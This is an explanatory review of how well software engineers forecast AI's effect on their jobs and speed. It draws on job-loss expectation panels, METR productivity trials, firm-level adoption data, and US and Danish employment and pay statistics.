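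In March 2024, the political scientists Menon and Zhang tried to make the threat feel closer to 2,440 US adults. Each read a text that said job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or that gave no date, and then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the texts hardly changed these expectations, and only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people found that date more credible.

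Keeping a belief after bad news can be reasonable rather than biased, because a national figure gives little information about any particular job, and a reader may have good reason to doubt a prediction of mass automation within two years. The German workers did revise their beliefs when the information was about their own occupation, which suggests that much of the gap comes from not knowing how general forecasts apply to oneself. The part of the gap that remained after they were told is the best evidence that some of it is due to optimism.

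### Questions that would settle it for developers

Nobody seems to have asked developers for the estimates that would distinguish between these explanations. A survey would need to ask each engineer to estimate three probabilities over the same period: her own chance of losing her job, the average chance for engineers with similar work and experience, and the average chance for all engineers. The table gives hypothetical average answers from experienced engineers.

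| Explanation | Own job | Similar engineers | All engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic alone | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Knowledge of belonging to a safer group | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| Optimism about oneself | 4% | 10% | 10% |

The second row is convincing only if other groups give higher answers. If juniors also put their own risk and that of similar engineers at 4%, every group thinks it is the safe one, and their answers can't average out to the higher risk they give the profession. The sample would therefore have to include juniors in proportion to their share of the profession. Respondents should also estimate how much the number of software jobs will change, since jobs can disappear without dismissals.

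A survey could first show a random half of respondents the reasons other engineers give for feeling safe, as Weinstein did with his students. If this brought their estimates of their own risk closer to their estimates for similar engineers, part of the gap came from forgetting that colleagues have the same advantages.

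## How well workers' forecasts about their jobs come true

Even a well-worded survey is of little use as a forecast if engineers can't predict what will happen to them. Economists have tested how well workers predict job loss in general by asking them for a percentage chance and interviewing them again later. The direct tests on developers instead cover how much faster they expect AI tools to make them.

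### Ranking and calibration

Workers' forecasts of job loss rank people well if those who report a higher risk lose their jobs more often. The forecasts are well calibrated if the stated chances match the actual rates of job loss. A group's forecasts can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

Suppose 200 engineers each estimate their chance of losing their job within a year. Half say 10% and half say 40%, so the average is 25%. The table shows three ways the year could turn out.

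| | Job losses among the 100 who said 10% | Job losses among the 100 who said 40% | Rate for all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking and good calibration | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Good ranking, poor calibration | 2 | 8 | 5% |
| No ranking, but right on average | 25 | 25 | 25% |

In the middle row, the worried engineers are four times as likely to lose their jobs as the others, as their answers implied, but both groups overstated their risk fivefold. A union could use these answers unadjusted to decide whom to advise first. A government estimating how many engineers will need unemployment benefit would have to divide the forecast risks by five, which it could do only if it knew from earlier years that engineers overstate their risk by that much.

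In the bottom row, the average is exactly right, but the individual answers don't show which engineers were at risk. An analyst who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that these engineers knew their own risk.

### What happened to workers who gave a number

The US Health and Retirement Study interviews the same people about every two years. In *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior* (working paper 2003, journal version 2004), Stephens compared respondents' estimates of their chances of losing their jobs with whether they later lost them. The estimates helped predict job loss even after Stephens accounted for the personal characteristics that usually go with it.

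Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, used 26,640 answers from the same study, given between 1992 and 2013 by employees under 65 with an average age of 56. They estimated their chance of losing their job in the next 12 months, and at the next interview those who had left that job said when and why. Hendren counted only involuntary losses within the 12 months.

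In *Fears and realisations of employment insecurity* (2009, published in a journal in 2012), Dickerson and Green did the same with large household panels in Germany and Australia. The Germans rated their chance of losing their job within two years from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The Australians could give any percentage for the next 12 months, and were told that not having a contract renewed counted as losing a job.

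| Country and years | Horizon | Average stated chance | Share who lost their job |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1992–2013 | 12 months | 15.7% | 3.1% |
| Germany, 1999–2005 | Two years | 21.4% | 9.7% |
| Australia, 2001–2007 | 12 months | 10.1% | 4.9% |

Workers overstated their risk of losing their job about fivefold in the United States and twofold in Germany and Australia. Their forecasts were much better at ranking workers by risk. In Germany, the share who lost their job rose with every step up the scale of expected risk, and in Australia it rose with nearly every step.

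On the German scale, 42% of people who said they were certain to lose their job lost it within two years, compared with 5.9% of those who said there was no chance. The first rate is about seven times the second, so the answers ranked people's risk well, but they were poorly calibrated because both groups were far too sure.

To measure how much job loss rose with workers' forecasts, Hendren compared workers of similar age, pay and tenure in similar occupations and industries. Among them, an answer 10 percentage points higher went with a job-loss rate about 0.8 points higher. With perfect calibration, the difference would have been 10 points. A typical worker who said 10% would have had an actual risk of roughly 2.6%, and one who said 60% would have had a risk of roughly 6.8%, more than twice as high, but would still most probably have kept her job.

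Workers' forecasts partly reflect changes in their own situations. When Hendren compared each worker's answers only with that worker's answers in other years, the relationship between forecasts and outcomes was almost as strong. A worker who gives a higher number than usual has therefore probably noticed a real change, such as a lost contract or a new owner.

PayCheck Guardian began selling private insurance against job loss in 2008 but stopped in 2009, and industry consultants suggested that its customers might know their own situation better than an insurer could. Hendren concludes that no insurer could sell such insurance at a profit at any price, because too many of the buyers would have reason to expect to lose their jobs.

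Answers in words can also rank people by their risk of losing their job, which matters because most surveys of developers use words. Until 1998, the German interviewers offered four answers, from "definitely" to "definitely not". Of those who chose "definitely", 42% lost their job, compared with 6.4% of those who chose "definitely not". But Dickerson and Green found that numerical answers predicted job loss better among 6,696 people who answered in words in 1998 and in numbers in 1999.

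### Why the stated chances are too high

Dickerson and Green tested two explanations that would make workers' forecasts of job loss more accurate than they look, and found little support for either. The first is that worried workers resign before their employer can dismiss them. But in Australia, workers who rated their chance of losing their job 10 points higher were only 0.4 points more likely to leave voluntarily. The second is that workers correctly expect to lose their job but misjudge when. However, only another 1.9% lost their job in the second year, and those who had given high chances were no more likely than others to be among them.

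Some of the excess comes from errors on a scale that starts at zero. A worker whose true risk is 3% can understate it by at most 3 points but overstate it by up to 97. Careless answers and misunderstandings therefore raise the average even if nobody is pessimistic. Hendren mentions this as a common problem with unlikely events and treats the answers as noisy measures of what people believe. Dickerson and Green found that in 5.3% of cases, Australians' stated chances of losing their job and of leaving it voluntarily added up to more than 100%, so a small minority had probably misunderstood the questions.

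*Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending*, a 2021 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, found that workers typically overestimate their chance of losing their job, most of all in economic downturns. Weissler's *Job loss expectations* (2023) used a European Central Bank survey of workers aged 25 to 59 in six euro area countries between 2020 and 2023. These workers, by contrast, predicted their own job loss well on average, though some lost jobs they had thought safe and others kept jobs they had expected to lose.

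These results are compatible with the evidence that people are optimistic about themselves, because optimism in that research means rating one's own risk below other people's. If the true risk is 5%, a worker who puts her own at 10% and her colleagues' at 20% is optimistic relative to them but still overestimates her own risk. Similarly, the low share of engineers who expect AI to replace them could reflect optimism relative to the profession, while the chances they would give of losing their own jobs could still turn out too high.

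Workers make the opposite mistake about finding another job after losing one, and are often too hopeful. Among Germans who lost their job, fewer than half of those who had said it would be easy to find an equally good one, which Dickerson and Green defined as paying at least 90% as much, had done so a year later. Nearly one in five of those who had thought it almost impossible succeeded. Here too, though, people who were more confident succeeded more often. An engineer who feels secure because she could always find another job may be right that her current job is safe but too hopeful about finding one as good.

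### From one year to five

There are reasons to doubt that the panel studies' results apply to forecasts about generative AI. Those studies covered one or two years, and workers were judging ordinary risks such as dismissal, the end of a contract or the closure of a business. The statement by Giray and colleagues that generative AI "will replace my current role" covers five years and concerns a cause that hardly existed when those workers answered.

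Hendren estimates that workers get about 80% of their information about a coming job loss in the year before it happens, and about 10% in the year before that. If AI-related losses follow the same pattern, an engineer who will lose her job in 2030 had very little information about it in 2025. A loss caused by steady improvement in AI tools could be easier to foresee than one caused by an employer's budget decision, because she can watch the tools improve.

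Du, Monninger and colleagues (2025) also found that people are slow to revise their expectations when the risks change. They reconstructed Americans' expectations of losing or finding a job back to 1978 and compared them with forecasts that a machine-learning model could have made at the time. Their finding is hard to reconcile with the Australian finding that workers overestimate the risk most in downturns, unless workers become worried late and stay worried after the worst is over. In either case, workers' forecasts are least reliable when conditions are changing quickly.

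In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. The work comes from METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic, the maker of Claude. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

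If AI tools improve twice as fast as an engineer assumed in 2025, the changes she expected by 2030 will arrive in about half the time. She may have been right about what AI would be able to do and still have given the wrong answer to a question about the next five years.

Correcting developers' answers with the error rates from the panel studies would also be a mistake. Hartley and colleagues found that US workers who used AI put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average. If they overstated their risk as much as the Germans did over the same horizon, the true figure would be about 11%. But the Germans were estimating their risk of losing their job for any reason in a fairly stable economy, and workers who overestimate that familiar risk may well underestimate a new one like AI.

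### Developers' forecasts of their own speed

METR tested developers' forecasts about AI in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in established open-source projects to which they regularly contributed. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the choice was random, any difference in average time between tasks with and without AI allowed must come from the tools or from chance.

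Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. At these rates, a developer doing a task that takes two hours without AI would expect to need 91 minutes with it, take 143, and afterwards believe she had taken 96.

Outside experts did no better. Economists had predicted a 39% time saving and machine-learning researchers 38%. The study's researchers examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, such as project size and the developers' experience with AI tools. They concluded that the experiment's design was unlikely to be the main cause, though they couldn't rule out some influence.

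The developers still misjudged AI's effect after doing the work, probably because a developer who finishes a task with AI doesn't learn how long the same task would have taken without it. She has to estimate that time, and nothing corrects her if she is wrong. By contrast, a worker who expects to lose her job and keeps it finds out that she was mistaken.

METR (2025) treated developers' poor estimates as a firmer result than the broader claim that AI slows developers down, which it suspected might not be true. One participant, writing in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, accepted that developers using early-2025 models on selected tasks could have been slower while believing they were faster, but objected to wider conclusions. He said the result had made him less confident in his own feeling of being faster.

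### What has changed since the trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten returning developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

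METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers' expectations interfered with the measurement. More developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part.

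An experiment can underestimate the time AI saves if developers choose which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, an average of 30%. If she submits only the six because she doesn't want to do the others without AI, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%.

Developers also found it hard to record their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran. After talking to participants, METR still thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier.

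The returning developers' 18% is fairly close to the 24% that participants had forecast for early 2025. The interval is too wide for a firm conclusion, but the forecast may have been more accurate for the tools of late 2025 than for the ones participants were using when they made it. When a technology changes this fast, a forecast can be wrong one season and about right the next, and researchers can't distinguish the two cases if a survey doesn't specify a date.

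METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, between February and April 2026 and asked how much more valuable their work was because of AI. Looking back to March 2025, the median answer was 1.3 times. It was 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. When the question was about speed, the median rose to 3 times.

METR distinguishes value from speed because people with AI tools take on tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Suppose Ana, the payroll engineer, uses an agent to build a chart of overtime costs in an hour instead of two days. She did that task many times faster, but if nobody needed the chart, the value of her work hardly rose.

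Some evidence suggests that the answers are too high. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group, although they may have overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether the 2.5 they forecast for 2027 matches what they report then. That would test how well people predict their own later impressions. If they overestimate the effect of AI in both years, the two numbers could match even though both are too high.

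The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants up to eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. It randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot compares two AI models, so it can't show how fast people would be without AI, but it gives an idea of how much one change of model can add. Engineers who base their expectations on the tools they used last year miss gains of this kind.

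### Why speed is only part of the forecast

Engineers can misjudge how fast they work and still be right about the future of their jobs, because the number of engineers a company employs depends on several things besides how long a task takes. The panel studies found that workers know something about their own risk of dismissal, perhaps because they know their manager's plans, the company's finances or the terms of their contract.

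Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured several of these steps with data on about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet done so. The comparison is fair if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

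| Outcome at the firm | Effect of adopting AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 30% more |
| Code submissions for review | 23% more |
| Finished tasks and projects | No detectable change, and at most 12% more |
| Total employment | No detectable change, and at most 2.9% less |
| Engineers employed | No detectable change, and at most 13.8% less |

Chen and Stratton traced the gap between code and finished work to code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the submitted code back for changes. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and has time to review 22. If agents raise the number written to 26, the team can release only 22, so writing 30% more code increases output by only 10%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* also describes a large increase in code without a matching rise in new software.

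An engineer on such a team might correctly report that she writes code much faster but wrongly conclude that her employer will soon need fewer people. Another might dismiss the tools because she sees little of the extra code reach customers, and overlook that her employer could fix the review problem, for example by using agents for reviews too. Chen and Stratton's result is also consistent with a decline in employment of up to 13 engineers at a firm of 100 because of agents.

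Mistakes about speed can still affect jobs if employers share them. Managers often learn about productivity from their engineers' impressions, and the expert forecasts in METR's trial were even less accurate than the developers' own. A manager who believes that AI saves 20% of the time may decide that four people can do the work of five. If the real effect is the 19% slowdown that METR measured in early 2025, that work will take about six people.

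The statement that generative AI "will replace my current role" therefore combines something workers can partly foresee, whether they will still have their job, with something they judge badly, whether AI is the cause. To judge the cause, they must estimate what the company would have done without AI, which is the same kind of comparison that the developers in the trial got wrong.

### When developers' forecasts fall due

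Researchers also test expectations by checking whether people act on them. Hendren found that when a worker put the chance of job loss above 50%, a spouse without a job was about 2 percentage points more likely to have started work than when the worker put it at zero. That is a large difference, since 3.9% of spouses did so on average. Households also spent 2.7% less on food in the one to two years before a job loss. But Stephens found little evidence that households that expected the loss cut their spending less once it happened.

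The available evidence on AI is mostly about intentions, such as the plans to train or change occupation that Lergetporer and colleagues and Golin and Rauh asked about. Stating a plan in a survey is much easier than spending months of evenings on a course. To learn whether workers acted on their forecasts, researchers would need to find out a year or two later who had enrolled, changed jobs or left the profession.

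None of these studies follows individual software engineers from a forecast about their job to the outcome. The panel studies covered workers of all kinds, Chen and Stratton followed firms, and METR measured time and perceived value. A panel of engineers would have to be large, because job loss is rare. If 3% of engineers lose their job in a year, a panel of 1,000 would have about 30 cases. If 20 of them were in the more worried half and 10 in the less worried half, the difference could just about be due to chance. With 5,000 engineers and the same rates, the split would be 100 to 50, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

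In 2025, Giray and colleagues asked people whether generative AI would replace their role within five years. About 40 agreed and about 118 disagreed. If the researchers can reach them all again between May and November 2030, when the five years end, they could test whether those who agreed were more likely to lose their role to AI. For example, if 12 people in each group had lost their role to AI by then, the risk would have been 30% among those who agreed and 10% among those who disagreed, even though most of the people who expected to be replaced would have been wrong.

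The respondents' calibration can't be measured because they didn't give probabilities, and a 21% agreement rate is consistent with a very wide range of expected losses. Researchers who want a more precise result in 2030 would have to ask engineers now for percent chances over a three-year horizon and keep a way to contact them again.

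## What has happened to software jobs and pay since the first surveys

The first surveys date from 2023, so employment records can now show how some of the developers' expectations have turned out. The comparison is provisional because Giray and colleagues' respondents were looking ahead to 2030. The best records come from the United States and Denmark and cover job losses, openings, beginners' prospects, changes in tasks, and pay.

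### More developers, but slower growth

US employers had 1,654,440 software developers on their payrolls in May 2024 and 1,687,890 a year later, a rise of 2%. Both figures come from the same official series, republished by bls-wages.pages.dev in *Software Developers salary* for 2024 and by officeblues.pages.dev for 2025. Each year's count draws on three years of employer surveys, so it would only partly reflect a recent downturn.

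The US government counts computer programmers separately from software developers. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a career guide updated in August 2026, developers design applications, while programmers write, modify and test code. The official count for May 2024 was 109,870 programmers, or one for every fifteen developers, according to salarybyoccupation.pages.dev. Because programmers' work is closest to what coding agents do, a fall in their number would not show that developers are losing jobs too.

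In practice, the work of programmers and developers overlaps. In *AI and Coder Employment*, the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) noticed that the government's task list implies that developers hardly write code, but developers' own descriptions of their work showed otherwise. They therefore grouped developers with programmers, database administrators and others as "coders", who make up about 3.7% of US workers.

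Crane and Soto used a monthly household survey to compare growth in coder employment before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The number of coders has kept growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the growth rate had nearly halved.

Growth in coding jobs could slow partly because the industries that employ coders are weak. To account for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if coders had remained a constant share of the workforce in each industry. For example, if half of all coders work for banks, which grow by 1%, and half for software contractors, which shrink by 2%, the number of coders should fall by 0.5%. If it falls by 3% instead, the other 2.5 points are specific to coders. In the data, weak industries explained some of the slowdown in the information sector, but a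 substantial part remained unexplained.

Employment can keep rising for years during a slowdown of this size. If the number of coders grows by 3% a year instead of 6%, after three years it is 9% higher than at the start but about 8% lower than it would have been. Engineers can therefore have more colleagues than before even when economists find fewer jobs than the earlier trend would have produced.

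Researchers at Boston University's TPRI (2026) argue that better tools make software cheaper, and that customers then buy so much more of it that the number of developers rises. The growth in US employment so far is consistent with this. Crane and Soto think this effect is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products.

### Fewer openings

The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects employment of software developers and testers to grow, but more slowly than it did before. The previous edition of its projections forecast 15% growth from 2024 to 2034, with about 129,200 openings a year. The 2026 edition forecasts 10% growth from 2025 to 2035, with about 106,100 openings a year. The two periods share nine years, so the 18% cut in yearly openings mostly reflects a changed forecast rather than one bad year.

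Only about 18,500 of the 106,100 projected yearly openings would come from growth. Most of the rest would arise when people retire or change occupation, and employers can choose not to fill those posts. These figures are official forecasts, not counts of advertised jobs.

The broadest recent evidence about hiring covers all white-collar work. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. The researchers said of the missing workers, "They're not being hired in the first place".

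White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, to about 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. To get back to its earlier trend, white-collar employment would have had to grow by about 800,000 over that period, so the total gap is about 1.5 million jobs. The 800,000 counts as a shortfall only if the old trend is a fair guide to the 2020s. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may explain some of the gap.

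In the report's data on job advertisements, the entry-level share in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. These are relative declines, so an average share of 20% would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. The drop is modest, but the share can stay the same even if the number of advertisements collapses. Advertisements are also an imperfect guide to hiring, because AI tools make it easier for employers to post vacancies they have little intention of filling.

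### Young workers in the payroll data

The most detailed evidence on beginners comes from ADP, which processes payrolls for US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. They matched each job title to an occupation, ranked the occupations by how far a language model could do their tasks, and divided them into five groups. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants, receptionists and customer service representatives.

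Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three groups. The most exposed jobs therefore have about 19% fewer young workers than they would if they had grown as fast as the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Total employment at the firms they studied rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%.

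The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. Neither figure is adjusted for events that affected a whole firm. In the first edition, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) reported a 13% decline after making that adjustment, so the 13% and 19% are not comparable.

The 19% is an average across many occupations, not a figure for software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list software development among the occupations in which employment of young workers fell substantially, and Stanford HAI reports that employment of young developers has fallen nearly 20% since 2024.

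Employers could reduce the number of young workers by dismissing them or by hiring fewer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted new hires and departures separately, as a share of the previous year's headcount. Both rates have fallen since 2022, and departures of young workers fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. The difference in young workers' employment between these jobs therefore came from hiring.

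The decline also varies with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic data that sort conversations with Claude by whether the person hands over a task or works on it with the model. Occupations where people hand over more tasks lost more young workers, while collaborative use was associated with slightly rising employment among workers over 40. Young workers' employment also fell most in the states where people use Claude most, by about 19% in the most exposed jobs. These patterns are consistent with AI being a cause, but they don't prove it.

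Fortune (2026) reported that PwC, a consulting firm, found headcount growing faster at companies that use AI heavily, while the entry-level share of new jobs appeared to shrink. According to Corridor Careers' *AI is disrupting the workforce from the bottom up*, data from the pay-research company Pave show that the share of employees aged 21 to 25 at large public technology companies halved between January 2023 and July 2025. A hiring freeze could cause this drop without any dismissals, because half of the people in that age group would turn 26 within two and a half years if their ages were evenly spread.

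### How strong the payroll evidence is

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell behind employment of the same age group in the least exposed. To see whether something other than AI could explain this gap, they compared occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows the size of the gap at firms that ADP served from 2018 onwards.

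| Occupations compared after allowing for | Shortfall in the most exposed group |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8% |
| Share of jobs offering remote work | 15.2% |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1% |
| All three | 8.0% |

The last figure has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the true value could be zero. Allowing for education makes the largest difference. This may be because pandemic schooling left recent graduates less prepared, in which case the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. Or AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

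Timing is a second difficulty. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, points out that AI models could do very little in 2022, and that two papers date the decline in hiring in exposed occupations to before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find the earlier decline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other occupations during the pandemic and have since lost about 30. They were back at their pre-pandemic position by late 2022 and then fell about 17 points below it, whereas a correction of the pandemic gains alone should have stopped at the old level.

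It is also unclear how well firms that use ADP represent the country. The sample has few very small firms, so it could miss young people who now join start-ups. In the Census Bureau's national survey, the 2022 to 2024 gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 2 points, compared with 13 points in the ADP payroll data. But the two sources nearly agree for professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points), and about half of US software developers work in those sectors. The national evidence is therefore stronger for software than for exposed jobs in general.

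Other researchers disagree about wider employment trends. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) contrasts two studies. Johnston and Makridis found that employment grew more in AI-exposed sectors through 2024, while Tucker found that early-career hiring fell right after ChatGPT's release. After adjustments, some of that decline may have begun before the release.

### Small effects in Denmark

The main evidence that AI has changed little so far comes from Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development (FlowingData, 2025), in late 2023 and 2024, with data covering 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces. The 2025 version of the paper found no significant effect on earnings or recorded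 hours in any occupation and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in earnings and hours among workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with changes among those that did not. In a later version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they ruled out effects larger than 2% after two years, and found none for intensive users, early adopters or early-career jobs either. In the March 2026 version of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they again report no effect on earnings or hours.

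The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. If they made up a tenth of an occupation, a 19% shortfall in their number would lower its total employment by 1.9%, and an average with a 2% margin could not rule out a drop that small. The Danish finding for early-career jobs is harder to reconcile with the ADP payroll data. Denmark may be different, or its data may cover too early a period.

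The method also can't detect a change that affects both groups of companies equally. If Danish companies that don't use chatbots also hire fewer beginners, because they expect AI to improve or because their customers buy less, the difference between the groups stays at zero. Humlum and Vestergaard also studied chatbots, and coding agents came into common use only later. Their results are strong evidence that the first two years of chatbots did not cut the pay or hours of Danish developers, but weak evidence about 2026.

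### Other explanations

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make it more expensive to finance projects that pay off years later, as many software projects do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation had been to earlier rate changes, and the gap barely changed. Their measure of sensitivity mostly reflects industries that produce goods, such as construction, so it may understate the effect on software. Better evidence against interest rates as the cause is that the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and then fell.

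Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, in 2021 and 2022, and may only have been correcting for that since. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded computer occupations from their analysis, the shortfall went from 19.3% to 19.0%. When they excluded technology firms, it was 16.6%. So the decline is not confined to software. But because the test leaves developers out, it can't show why companies hire fewer young developers. Over-hiring may still explain much of the fall in software jobs, while AI explains the fall in customer service.

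Crane and Soto's method can't separate the effect of AI from a correction of over-hiring either. If a bank hired too many engineers in 2021 and then stopped hiring them while its other departments grew, the method would show a shock specific to coders, just as it would if AI were the cause. In a summary published in February, the Burning Glass Institute attributed job losses in white-collar sectors to companies correcting over-hiring, streamlining their operations and automating work (*Axios Macro*, 2026).

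**Taxes.** From 2022, US companies had to spread the deduction for software development costs over five years instead of taking it all in the year they spent the money. A company that earned $1 million and paid all of it to developers made no profit, but if it could deduct only $100,000 of the salaries in the first year, it owed tax on $900,000. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the US.

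Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to the tax explanation with the same test, which excludes technology firms and computer occupations and so again can't show whether the explanation holds for developers. If the tax rule had been the main cause, hiring should have begun to recover after July 2025, but the gap for all exposed occupations widened from 15% to 19%. Separate data on young developers over those months would be a better test.

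**Offshoring.** Employers may also be hiring developers in cheaper countries instead of at home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers also lost ground in the more exposed of the jobs that can't be done remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist. Offshoring can't easily explain that, but it could still affect developers, who can work from anywhere. Many US coders work for contractors that write software for other companies. If a contractor keeps its managers in the US and moves the coding abroad, Crane and Soto's calculation attributes the loss to a shock specific to coders. Neither study measures how much software work has moved abroad.

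In the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*, Lambert and Schindler argue that young people learn less when colleagues are not in the office and are therefore less worth hiring. Schindler added that AI may still matter but was not the main cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to their own data and found that exposure to AI still predicted a decline, so the disagreement probably comes from the data: Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls.

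Causes other than AI explain part of the decline in employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations as a whole, but probably not all of it. All of these causes affected software at once, and nobody has yet separated out AI's share of the decline there. Survey statements such as "GenAI will decrease the number of available SE-related jobs" predict that AI will cause a decrease, but the employment data so far confirm only the decrease itself.

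### Changed tasks and slower pay rises

The expectation that work would change has the least disputed support. Humlum and Vestergaard found that new AI-related tasks were widespread in Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) reports that employers introduced responsibilities in content generation, AI oversight and system integration. Workers who adopted chatbots also tended to move into better-paid occupations where the tools were more useful, but too few did so to raise average earnings. Web developers reported a rapid rise in AI-written code to Greif, and Chen and Stratton measured longer code reviews, which suggests that software work has changed at least as much.

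Pay has risen, but by less than for the typical American worker. The table compares official US figures for the two most recent years.

| Yearly pay | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers, median | $133,080 | $135,980 | +2.2% |
| Software developers, lowest-paid quarter earn less than | $103,050 | $105,210 | +2.1% |
| Software developers, best-paid tenth earn more than | $211,450 | $214,670 | +1.5% |
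| Computer programmers, median | $98,670 | $100,390 | +1.7% |
| All occupations, median | $49,500 | $50,980 | +3.0% |

A change in who is employed can distort average pay. Suppose a company has four juniors on $90,000 and six seniors on $160,000, an average of $132,000. If two juniors leave and aren't replaced, the average rises 8% to $142,500, though nobody has had a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers after ChatGPT's release, and they suggest this effect as one possible reason.

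To avoid the problem, they also followed people who stayed with the same employer. After inflation, base pay grew a little more slowly for those in exposed jobs, and not only for the young. Starting salaries for young people showed no clear relation to AI. The pay differences are small compared with the employment gap, but base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which are an important part of many developers' income, so any cuts to those would not appear in this data.

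### Why a hiring freeze escapes the surveys

A profession can shrink without layoffs, because employers can leave posts empty when people retire or change careers. This can happen even if every engineer who told a survey that AI would not take over her role was right. Ana, the payroll engineer, still has her post, but when a colleague retired, the company never advertised the vacancy.

Leaving posts empty hurts the people who would have filled them, both experienced engineers from other companies and new graduates. Surveys of software engineers miss graduates who take other work, such as a job in a shop, however many employed engineers they sample. To count them, researchers would have to follow a whole class of computing graduates, including those who never found work in software.

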